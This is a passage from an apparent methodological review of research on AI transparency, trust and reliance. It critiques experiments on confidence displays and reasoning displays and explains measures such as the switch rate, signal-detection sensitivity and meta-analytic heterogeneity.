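In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy studied both confidence scores and explanations in a task where people predicted incomes with an AI's help. Confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the model, but explanations had no noticeable effect on this. Judging better when to trust the model was not enough by itself to make the final decisions more accurate.

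*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), crosses the two in a military task. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose one of two uncrewed vehicles. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easy they were to spot, and the importance of each factor varied between missions. Conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to decide, then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

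Every student used a low-transparency display for 100 missions and a high-transparency one for the other 100, and the researchers balanced the order. The low display showed only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. The high display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, which conditions it had considered and how it had calculated each score. If the aid had overlooked the rain, for example, the symbol for rain was missing. To stop students from rejecting the advice whenever they found a mistake, the researchers included some missions where the aid made a mistake but still recommended the better vehicle.

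About half of the students (67) also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these words meant 90% and 60%, and the aid was right exactly that often.

| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, no confidence | 85% | 72% | 2.29 |
| High, no confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.58 |
| Low, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 2.52 |
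| High, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.62 |

Students used the advice more accurately with the high display. They also decided about a second faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. But almost all the improvement in accuracy came from accepting correct advice more often. They rejected wrong advice about as often as before, even though the high display showed the aid's mistakes.

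Confidence information had no overall effect on any of these outcomes, but students' decisions did vary with the level of confidence shown. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of right advice and rejected 74% of wrong advice. So lower confidence made them warier of both right and wrong advice. This happened with both displays, which counts against the idea that low confidence would lead people to consult the reasons to find out what was wrong.

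The study shows that this reasoning display was more useful than these confidence labels, but not that reasons are generally more useful than confidence. The labels had little room to help. In practice missions without the aid, students chose correctly about 83% of the time. If a student accepted all the highly confident advice and decided the other missions alone, then in 100 missions she would get 45 of the 50 with highly confident advice right, and about 41 or 42 of the other 50. That is only three or four more than she would get with no aid. A student who checked the high display perfectly, however, could have caught every wrong recommendation.

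The high display may also have helped students with the task itself. It gave them scores they would otherwise have had to work out from the map, and those scores were mostly correct when the advice was correct. This would explain why students decided faster and accepted more correct advice without rejecting more wrong advice.

An earlier experiment from the same research group partly addresses this. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, showed all 193 participants the finished scores but showed only half of them how the aid had calculated those scores. That half still decided faster, averaging 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and correctly accepted right advice in 94% of cases instead of 88%. An acceptance counted as correct only if the participant also said whether the aid's information was accurate,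 which seeing the calculation may have made easier. Again, they did not reject more wrong advice, but this time the fuller display didn't raise trust.

Gegoff and colleagues tested both displays with an aid that was 65% reliable for half of the participants and 90% reliable for the others. With the less detailed display, participants handled correct advice less well when the aid was less reliable, but with the fuller display they handled it about equally well at both levels of reliability. Showing the calculation therefore seems to have prevented the extra disuse that comes with a less reliable aid.

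The reliability conditions in that design, however, varied the aid's accuracy and its description together. People with the 65% aid read that it was "only reasonably reliable", while people with the 90% aid read that it was "highly reliable" but not perfect. Trust averaged 2.30 out of 5 with the 65% aid and 3.14 with the 90% aid, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the description.

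The missions were otherwise well matched. Three-quarters of them were identical for both aids, including whether the advice was right, and the main results held when Gegoff and colleagues analysed only those missions.

### An instruction tested against an older study

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) seems at first to reach a similar conclusion, that information about an aid's method helps and confidence ratings don't. Students used advice from an aid called Caskade to steer a ship away from a collision. The rules of the sea generally favour turning right, to pass behind the other ship, but Caskade sometimes recommended turning left because that was safer.

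In the first experiment, the researchers told all 72 students that Caskade took the rules into account. Students followed 72% of its correct advice to turn. The researchers compared this with 66% in a 2020 study and concluded that explaining the method had raised compliance.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the instruction wasn't the only change. In the 2020 study, Caskade did not consider the rules, so the researchers had changed the algorithm as well as what students read about it. The newer algorithm penalised left turns, so when it did recommend one, the case for it may have been stronger. The scoring now also rewarded students for following the rules. The two studies had different participants, who weren't randomly assigned to one or the other.

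The size of the increase is also uncertain. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to left turns, where it reports that compliance rose from 48% to 61%. But its introduction gives the earlier figure for left turns as 63%, in which case compliance didn't rise. The paper is also inconsistent about safety. It reports in the discussion of the first experiment that ships kept a safer distance than in 2020, but in the general discussion that they didn't.

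A proper test would be easy to run. All students would use the new algorithm under the new scoring, and a randomly chosen half would read that Caskade considers the rules. The other half would read an equally long sentence about something they already knew, such as how the steering works.

The second experiment did randomise its 56 students. Half saw a confidence rating with each piece of advice and half did not. The ratings had no detectable effect on compliance, safety or trust. When Caskade was wrong, students with ratings followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those without. The difference is in the unwanted direction, but with so few students it could easily be due to chance.

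These ratings were also less informative than they could have been. On the easiest problems, Caskade was always right but gave confidence ratings of only 75% to 80%. On the hardest, it was wrong about 41% of the time and gave ratings of 65% to 69%. A student who believed the ratings would have thought the hard problems only slightly riskier than the easy ones. Across both groups, students already followed advice less on hard problems (64%) than on easy ones (81%), perhaps because they could see that the ships would pass close together or had learned from feedback. They may therefore have learned little from the ratings that they hadn't already worked out.

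A low confidence rating can also suggest that a problem is difficult. A student who sees "65%" might rely on Caskade less because it is unsure, or more because the student now expects to struggle too. If these reactions cancel out, average reliance will not change, even though the rating influenced many decisions. Asking students how likely they think they are to answer correctly without Caskade would reveal the second reaction.

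### Is confidence a form of transparency?

Neither paper found that confidence information improved decisions overall. They appear to disagree about whether transparency works because they classify confidence differently. Pharmer and colleagues call confidence ratings a form of transparency and report that this form brought no benefit, while Tatasciore and colleagues treat confidence as distinct from transparency and report that transparency helped but confidence did not.

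Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that confidence overlaps with Level 3 of the SAT model, which includes uncertainty. They separate it because it concerns how likely the advice is to be right and doesn't explain how the aid works. Pharmer and colleagues define transparency more broadly, as any information about a system that helps people understand it and trust it to the right degree, a definition that clearly includes confidence.

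This is a disagreement about what to call something, so no experiment can settle it. The broader usage seems preferable, provided that authors name the kind of transparency they mean. People who ask for transparent AI often want to know when it is likely to be wrong, and a definition that left out confidence would exclude that. But a paper that tests only confidence should say in its title that it concerns transparency about reliability, so that readers who want to know whether giving reasons helps can look elsewhere.

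### Checking what changed

A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed and understood the intended difference. In most studies that include such a check, researchers apply it only to the kind of transparency they meant to vary. They need to check the other kinds as well to detect unintended changes in them.

In *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust*, Yu and Li (2022) asked 235 people with work experience to imagine a job at a car company where an AI assigned the tasks. One group read only the AI's decision, and the other also read about the reasons and the process behind it. Perceived transparency averaged 4.47 out of 7 in the first group and 5.01 in the second, so the study's single check, on perceived transparency, succeeded. But trust hardly differed, with an estimated effect of 0.09 points and a margin of error from −0.23 to 0.40.

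People who perceived more transparency rated the AI as more effective but also felt more uncomfortable with it. Yu and Li suggest that perceived effectiveness raises trust while discomfort lowers it, which could help explain why earlier studies disagree. Their figures give this explanation little support. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives an increase in trust of about 0.11 points through effectiveness and a decrease of about 0.015 points through discomfort, so the decrease is far too small to cancel the increase.

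The researchers also randomised only the text, not people's perceptions of transparency and effectiveness, or their discomfort. Someone already enthusiastic about AI might rate both transparency and effectiveness highly regardless of the text. The study therefore doesn't establish that perceiving transparency causes the other reactions. It does show that perceived transparency and perceived competence tend to go together, which is reason enough to measure both.

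Researchers can use the TechTra scales as a starting point for checking several kinds of transparency at once. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach) presents two sets of ten statements that people rate from 1 to 7. One set measures how transparent a product seems, and the other measures how transparent people want it to be. The statements in the first set begin "It seems transparent to me" and cover different types of information. The table matches some of them to the four kinds and adds a question with a right answer for each.

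| Kind | TechTra statement, adapted | Question for the radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "…how accurately the program works" | About how many of its last 1,000 scans did it sort correctly? |
| Reasoning | "…why the program behaves the way it does" | What did it notice on the scan you just saw? |
| Agency | "…what the program will do next" | Can it move a scan down the queue without approval? |
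| Risk | None | What could happen to a patient if it misses a tumour? |

If the experiment varies only the reasons, only the answers about reasoning should differ between the groups. A difference in the first row would suggest that the reasons also changed beliefs about accuracy. Researchers have to write their own statement about risk because no TechTra statement mentions harm.

The questions in the last column are necessary because the scales measure only perception. Hein and colleagues stress this and recommend separate questions about what users know. Someone can feel that a program's accuracy is clear and still get the figure wrong, as most of Short's students did when they compared the two services.

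The statements may also be a poor way to distinguish the kinds of transparency. In a survey of 191 people about washing machines, YouTube and chatbots, those who rated a product highly on one draft statement tended to rate it highly on the others. A radiologist who likes the reasons might therefore give higher ratings in every row. Questions with right answers are less prone to this problem.

One of the ten statements is about whether it is clear how much one can trust the product. A design professional who tried the scales objected that trust is a consequence of transparency, not a part of it. Hein and colleagues reply that the statement measures whether people know how far they can trust a product, not whether they do trust it. The distinction is real, but participants may not notice it, so leaving the statement out is safer in an experiment with trust as the outcome.

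The checks should come after the last scan, because a question about the program's mistakes might prompt radiologists to look for them. Questions about a particular scan are difficult to answer by then, so researchers could put those to a separate group who see the same displays but whose decisions aren't included in the results.

Researchers should report the result for everyone and then, separately, how it differs for those who passed a check, rather than simply dropping everyone who failed. If they drop the radiologists who skim the reasons, those who remain in that group will be more careful on average than those in the group without reasons, so random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable.

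### Real products show everything at once

One could object that testing each kind of transparency separately is artificial. A hospital's program may show a flag, a reason, a confidence figure and a warning on the same screen, so radiologists using it would never see just one of them. On this view, researchers should test them together.

If the question is whether to buy the product, researchers should compare the complete screen, leaks included, with the bare flag. But the manufacturer will change the screen next year, and this comparison won't show whether removing the reasons would do any harm. Another hospital with a different package can also learn little from it. A factorial design serves both aims because one of its groups sees everything. Comparing that group with the one that sees only the flag tests the package, and the remaining groups show what each part contributes.

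In an experiment reported in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), 180 people decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Some saw information about conditions such as the weather, some saw a one-sentence reason for the advice, some saw both, and some saw neither. People made the right final decision about 70% of the time with neither and about 80% with either or both. A manufacturer that had tested only the full package would have seen the ten-point gain but would not have known that either part alone could produce about the same gain.

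The comparison has the same weakness as the first Caskade experiment. Data for the group that saw neither display and the group that saw only the conditions came from earlier experiments, so Srivastava and Feigh did not randomly assign people across all four groups. People who saw the conditions also had to judge whether those conditions were safe, and then learned whether the AI agreed. Some of their improvement may come from this extra step.

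A more practical difficulty is that crossing all four kinds of transparency takes 16 groups, which few researchers can fill with radiologists. Starting with the full screen and removing one kind at a time takes only five, but it can badly mislead when two kinds serve the same purpose. In the Mars task, removing only the reasons or only the conditions from the full display would have made almost no difference. A designer might conclude that both were useless and delete them, and performance would drop by ten points.

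A hospital that can run only four groups would do better to cross the two kinds of transparency it is most likely to change and keep the rest of the screen as usual for everyone. For example, all the radiologists could see the notice about agency and the warning about missed tumours, and only the reasons and confidence figures would vary. The result would then apply to reasons and confidence figures on the screen that the hospital's radiologists will use.

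## Measuring trust, reliance and the quality of decisions

Suppose the hospital runs this experiment and reports that reasons "improved trust". This could mean that radiologists rated the program more highly, followed it more often or caught more of its mistakes. They could catch more mistakes even while rating the program lower and agreeing with it less. The claim is even more ambiguous if it doesn't specify the kind of transparency. With four kinds of transparency and five common outcomes, "transparency improves trust" could mean any of 20 things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

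### Trust questionnaires

In most trust questionnaires, people rate several statements about a system, and researchers average the ratings. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a 12-item scale that Jian and co-workers published in 2000. Other researchers ask a single question, which is quick enough to repeat after every decision.

People can only trust a system, in the usual sense, if they have something to lose. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that experiments often left out parts of the definition of trust, such as vulnerability. A participant who rates an imaginary program for a fixed fee isn't vulnerable to its mistakes, so a high rating may express only a good opinion of it, not trust. Vereschak and co-authors advise giving participants a stake in the task.

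The questions in a trust questionnaire also need to be about trust. The Caskade experiments used a five-item questionnaire written for them, and one item was about whether participants had followed the advice, which is a matter of reliance. Including that item in a trust score would make trust and reliance look more closely related than they are.

The same scale can have different names in different papers. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' "subjective trust" and how often they followed the AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation, apparently from the same data, but calls the questionnaire measure "subjective reliance". Conversely, Ebinger and colleagues note that some researchers call reliance "trust behavior". Readers therefore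 have to look at what participants did or answered to know what a study measured.

### How well trust predicts reliance

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.425 means trust ratings account for about 18% of the differences in how often people followed the advice.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust and dependence, their word for relying on automation. On average, the correlation between the two across people was quite low. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. Using trust ratings to predict changes in behaviour would therefore overestimate them.

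The correlations in *Transparent systems, opaque results* were higher. Trust correlated with compliance at 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, the correlation was 0.59 for students who saw confidence ratings and 0.67 for those who didn't. Even a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in compliance. Some of the unexplained variation may be due to measurement error, because answers to a few questions at the end of a session measure trust imprecisely.

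Transparency can also affect beliefs without affecting behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* describes a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped them judge how reliable the system was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

People's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it partly because they compare the system with themselves. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found that people doing a simulated warehouse task used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. A radiologist who rates her trust in a program at 8 out of 10 and her confidence in her own reading at 9 has a reason to overrule it when they disagree. Researchers should therefore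 include both trust and self-confidence in their questionnaires.

The best evidence that trust predicts reliance comes from measuring trust repeatedly. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) gave each participant 30 problems. For each problem, participants decided alone, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence, decided again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. This rating correlated strongly with whether they accepted the AI's next recommendation when it contradicted their own answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

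These results fit with a low correlation between trust and reliance across people. A cautious doctor and a bold one might give the same trust rating but rely on the AI to different degrees, even if each relies on it less after losing some trust. Nobody assigned the doctors' trust at random, however, so a mistake by the AI could have lowered a doctor's trust and separately prompted her to check the next diagnosis more carefully. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer moments of high and low trust from the interactions alone but couldn't do so accurately, so behaviour was a poor substitute for asking people about their trust.

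### From agreement to sensitivity

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It includes cases where the person would have reached the same answer alone. The switch rate avoids this by counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. It is the share of those cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer.

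For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If a radiologist first measures a spot at 20 millimetres, receives a program's estimate of 30 and settles on 25, the weight of advice is 0.5.

In research on alarms, as Patton's dissertation explains, "reliance" has the narrower meaning of agreeing with a system when it gives no alarm, while "compliance" means agreeing when it gives one. At the hospital, clearing an unflagged scan would be reliance and sending on a flagged one would be compliance. Tumours the program missed would mainly reduce reliance, and its false alarms would mainly reduce compliance, so a study of the program should report the two separately.

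None of these measures takes into account whether the advice was right. To do that, researchers need two rates: the hit rate, H, which is the share of right advice that people accept, and F, the share of wrong advice that they accept. The correct rejection rate is 1 − F.

Signal detection theory combines H and F into a measure of sensitivity and a measure of bias:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

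The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is zero if people accept right and wrong advice equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling right advice from wrong. Bias, c, is negative if people tend to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it.

If a participant accepts all or none of the advice of one type, z is infinite. This happens often when there are only a few wrong recommendations. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of recommendations before calculating each rate.

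### Three displays and three rankings

In a hypothetical experiment, an aid gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, in a task with two possible answers. One group sees only the advice, another also sees the aid's confidence, and a third sees its reasoning.

| | No display | Confidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 10 | 4 | 15 |
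| Overall acceptance | 74% | 64% | 91% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| Correct rejection rate | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Bias (c) | −0.42 | 0.08 | −1.16 |
| Final accuracy | 74% | 76% | 81% |

When a task has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. The number of correct final decisions is therefore the number of right recommendations accepted plus the number of wrong ones rejected.

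Acceptance was highest with the reasoning display and lowest with the confidence display. Sensitivity was highest with the confidence display and lowest with no display. Accuracy was highest with the reasoning display, followed by the confidence display. Only the reasoning group was more accurate than the aid would have been alone (80%), by one percentage point.

People with the confidence display were much better at telling right advice from wrong, but they rejected too much advice overall. They rejected 16 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, people with their sensitivity would do best with a bias of about −0.91. They would then accept about 87 of the 100 recommendations and get about 85% of the answers right. The group with reasoning was already close to the best it could do with its lower sensitivity. A designer who looked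 only at accuracy would discard the confidence display, even though adding a reminder that the aid is usually right might be enough to fix the problem.

Ranking by accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm is 36 units with no display, 28 with confidence and 34 with reasoning. The confidence display is then the best of the three, even though people's decisions are the same.

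### What people would have answered alone

Some of the wrong advice people accept matches mistakes they had already made. Suppose the users with no display first answered alone and got 62 of the 100 cases right: 50 of the 80 where the aid was right, and 12 of the 20 where it was wrong. After seeing the advice, they kept every answer that matched it. They accepted ten wrong recommendations, but they had already given the same wrong answer in eight of those cases, so the aid misled them in only two.

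Researchers disagree about how to score this, so a paper could report any of three percentages for these users as "over-reliance". Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies took the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and gives 10 out of 20, or 50%. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases where the AI was wrong and the person first disagreed with it, which gives 2 out of 12, or 17%. Raees and Papangelis's own formula divides by all initial disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong, which gives 2 out of 42, or 5%.

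Another ten studies took the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and co-workers introduced in 2023. It uses two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of people's initial mistakes that they correct when the AI gives them the right answer. Here they corrected 14 out of 30, or 47%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of people's right initial answers that they keep when the AI contradicts them with a wrong one. Here they kept 10 out of 12, or 83%.

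*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) adds that, in this framework, reliance counts as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. These users were right 74% of the time and the aid 80%, so their reliance would not count as appropriate, whatever their two scores were.

The remaining two studies took the dominance view, which is concerned with whether the AI's influence on people is beneficial or detrimental. A change from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "beneficial over-reliance" in this view and appropriate reliance in the traditional view.

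The appropriateness view has no category for people who abandon an answer that they share with the AI, which can matter for confidence displays. In the invented example, users with the confidence display accepted only four wrong recommendations. If their first answers were as good as the other group's, they must have abandoned at least four wrong answers that the AI had also given, perhaps because its low confidence made them reconsider. The switch rate would not capture this benefit either.

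Thirteen of the 22 studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Other measures can also capture under-reliance, but in a study that reported only over-reliance, a display that made people reject all of the AI's advice would get a perfect score.

### Separating too much reliance from poor choices

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of using AI advice badly. People may accept too much or too little of it overall, or accept about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Like the switch rate, the paper's measure of reliance covers only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's.

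One method compares people's performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, then chooses the answer more likely to be right. The baseline is the performance from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. The difference between the ideal and the baseline is the most that combining the two could add.

Suppose the 42 disagreements in the invented example fall into two types. Thirty involve sharp images, and the aid is right on 27 of them. The other 12 involve blurred images, and the aid is right on only three. An ideal decision-maker would follow the aid on the sharp images and the person on the blurred ones, and would get 86 of the 100 cases right. The baseline is 80, so combining the person's and the aid's judgments could add at most six points.

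Guo and colleagues separate the two kinds of loss by also calculating how well the ideal decision-maker could do if it had to accept the AI's answer as often as the participants did. The table is based on the assumption that the group with reasoning gave the same first answers as the group with no display.

| | No display | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the aid when they disagreed with it | 38% | 79% |
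| Actual accuracy | 74% | 81% |
| Best accuracy at that level of reliance | 74.8% | 84.5% |
| Best accuracy at any level | 86% | 86% |
| Lost through too much or too little reliance | 11.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Lost through accepting the wrong cases | 0.8 points | 3.5 points |

The ideal decision-maker would follow the aid in 71% of disagreements. People with no display followed it far too rarely, and people who saw its reasoning followed it slightly too often. The reasoning display nearly removed the loss from relying on the aid too much or too little overall, but increased the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A designer who wanted to improve the display further should help people recognise blurred images, not just tell them to trust the aid less. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining person and aid could add, which is six points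 here.

They applied the method to three earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from having the human answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to showing that people and AI can do better together. Stating the AI's accuracy led to better choices about which advice to accept than highlighting the influential words did. This is surprising, since an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review. The figure may have led people to overrule the AI only when they were very sure.

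Bansal and co-workers suggested that explanations didn't help people in their experiment because they caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but found that this made their decisions only slightly worse. Most of the loss in decision quality came from accepting the AI's advice in the wrong cases, so warning people to rely on it less would have addressed the smaller problem.

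In the third experiment, by Fogliato and co-workers, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. With the AI's help, they did better than people alone when they estimated the probability of re-arrest, but only about as well when they answered yes or no. The form of the answer can therefore affect whether advice seems to help.

The method requires each participant's own answer, and ideal performance is difficult to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the recorded cases as the full set of possible cases, which overestimates how well an ideal decision-maker would do and can exaggerate the room for improvement. They report that their conclusions held with a more conservative estimate.

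### An outcome for each kind of transparency

When an experiment shows people an AI's overall accuracy, the main outcome should be how close their reliance comes to the level that would give the best decisions. Bias is a reasonable substitute if researchers did not collect people's answers before showing them the advice. Confidence figures for individual cases are meant to help people tell good advice from bad, so sensitivity is the better main outcome for experiments that show these figures.

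Studies that show people an AI's reasoning should report both the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, with sensitivity as a summary, because reasons can persuade people to accept advice as well as help them check it. These studies also need many cases of wrong advice. If a radiologist sees only four wrong flags, one lucky guess changes her correct rejection rate by 25 percentage points.

Studies of transparency about agency can use, as their main outcome, a trust questionnaire that names who or what is being trusted, because a disclosure such as "I wrote this letter with the help of AI" may change people's attitudes without giving them any advice to follow. If an AI has acted on its own, a better outcome is how often people approve actions it shouldn't have taken.

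The best outcome measure for transparency about risk is the total harm or loss from people's decisions, including the time and effort spent checking. Accuracy is a poor substitute, because it may fall when people respond sensibly to the disclosure. Researchers should also report whether people check more often when an error would do more harm.

Some advice can't be scored against a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes this point about personal and moral advice, and instead studies how people choose between AI advisors whose decisions and reasons match their values to different degrees. Researchers can still measure trust, switching and choice of advisor in such cases, but they shouldn't describe any of these as appropriate reliance.

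When a task has correct answers, every study should also report the accuracy of the final decisions alongside the accuracy of the person alone and the AI alone. Researchers should choose the main outcome before they collect data. In the invented example, a researcher who chose it after seeing the results could conclude that either the confidence display or the reasoning display was better.

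## Comparing and combining results from different studies

Reviews of experiments on transparency and trust often report conflicting results. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes one study in which graphics and text about an AI's decision process raised trust. In another, the degree of transparency did not significantly affect trust in a simulated military task, and in a third, more transparency lowered trust in an AI that helped people rate movies. *Employees’ Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences’ Transparency and Opacity* also reports mixed results. Transparency raised trust in automated leadership, made no difference to trust in a system that recommended artworks, and in a third case helped up to a point and then did harm.

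People may want some information but not too much, as both papers suggest. But according to the review, researchers lack clear operational definitions of transparency, so the results may conflict simply because the studies tested different things.

### A sentence with three gaps

The claim "transparency raises trust" cannot be assessed because it does not specify the kind of information, the audience or the outcome. "The medicine works" is incomplete in the same way, since it does not specify the medicine, the patients or the illness.

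If "transparency raises trust" means that every kind of transparency raises every audience's trust, it is false, because people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments trusted others less after those others disclosed using AI. The weaker claim that some kind of transparency raises somebody's trust is true but doesn't help a designer. Most reviews treat the statement as a claim about the average effect, which depends on how much weight each kind of transparency and each audience gets. Nobody has said how much a confidence figure for pilots should count relative to an explanation for loan applicants, so in practice the weights depend on which studies researchers happen to have run.

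The sentence is therefore neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone fills the gaps. A more specific claim, such as "Telling radiologists the program's record raises their ratings of trust in it," can be true or false, at least for a given program and record, and another team can contradict it. Specification doesn't explain away every disagreement, since two teams that fill the gaps the same way and get opposite results still have a contradiction to resolve.

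When comparing studies, differences between their audiences are probably the easiest to overlook. *Employees’ Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences’ Transparency and Opacity* reports an experiment in which 375 people with work experience read about an AI that forecast a drinks company's sales. Half of them also read how the AI reached its forecast. This information made people see more opportunity in working with the AI, but the effect depended on how much they said they knew about AI. The published coefficients imply a gain of about half a point on a seven-point scale for people whose self-reported knowledge was one standard deviation below average, and almost no gain for people one standard deviation above it.

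Participants rated their own knowledge after reading about the AI, so the explanation may have affected those ratings. Even so, the result suggests that studies of novices and specialists could reach different but correct conclusions about the same text.

The outcome can also account for a disagreement, since a display may change people's trust without changing their reliance.

### Eight studies and an average that fits none of them

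A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Suppose eight teams test whether transparency changes trust. Four show a confidence figure, and each finds that trust falls by 0.20 standard deviations, perhaps because people learn how unsure the system is. The other four show the system's reasoning, and each finds that trust rises by 0.40 standard deviations. Every result has a standard error of 0.10.

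Reviewers usually combine such results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and estimates its average.

| | All eight studies | Confidence only | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect on trust | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval | −0.12 to 0.32 | −0.30 to −0.10 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| I² | 90% | 0% | 0% |

I² is the estimated share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. To calculate it, the reviewer squares each result's distance from the average, measured in standard errors, and adds up the squares. Here each result is three standard errors from the average, so the total is 72. Chance alone would give about 7, the number of studies minus one. The excess is 65, or 90% of the total.

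All eight studies found that transparency had a statistically significant effect on trust, and none found an effect near 0.10, but a reader who saw only the first column would conclude that there was no clear effect. The results within each group agree perfectly, which would not happen with real data.

The average also depends on what researchers choose to study. If six of the eight teams had tested reasoning and only two had tested confidence, the combined effect would be 0.25, with an interval from about 0.06 to 0.44. The reviewer would then report that transparency raises trust, although the effect of each display is unchanged.

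A high I² indicates that the studies differ but doesn't identify the cause. If all the confidence studies had used pilots and all the reasoning studies had used students, the same table could reflect the difference between pilots and students rather than the kind of transparency. Nobody assigned studies to groups at random, so comparing groups of studies provides weaker evidence than an experiment that tests both displays on the same sort of people.

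### Combining raw data, confidence and instructions

In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined experiments on several forms of transparency, including showing operators the raw data behind an aid's advice, showing the aid's confidence in its judgement, and giving instructions about its algorithm. The instructions are about the aid's reasoning. The confidence ratings are about its reliability, although some researchers wouldn't call them transparency. The raw data show what the aid worked from, but they may also help operators do the task themselves.

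Short quotes the combined effect sizes, which are presumably in standard deviations.

| | Overall | Routine operation | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

These benefits are large enough to make it hard to believe that transparency never helps, but a designer can't use them to decide which form to build. An average would also hide the difference between the two right-hand columns, since dependence rose about four times as much in failures as in routine operation. The greater dependence on failed automation may not have been misuse, because people also made fewer errors. They may have depended more on the parts that still worked, which a combined figure for dependence can't show.

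A broad average can also make results seem contradictory. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports no benefit from confidence ratings and describes this as contrary to expectations based on the meta-analysis. The findings conflict only if the combined effect holds for confidence ratings in particular, and raw data and instructions could have produced most of the benefit. The earlier experiments on confidence that the paper cites are a better comparison. The paper describes their results as beneficial, so its own result is still somewhat surprising.

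The same problem affects comparisons between meta-analyses. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from ten studies that transparency improves performance, whereas Sargent and colleagues found a large fall in errors. The two analyses may have included different mixtures of displays. Ten studies may also have been too few to detect a real benefit.

### Ninety studies of explanations

Atf and Lewis (2025) limited their meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, to explainability, which mostly falls under transparency about reasoning. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 and kept 90 of the 1,305 they found. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

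The interval is narrow because the analysis covers many studies, but it applies only to the average correlation. The true correlation varies between studies (I² = 78%), and the published estimate of that variation implies a range from about zero to a little under 0.4 in most studies. A designer who expects a correlation of 0.196 from a new explanation could easily find none, or one nearly twice as large.

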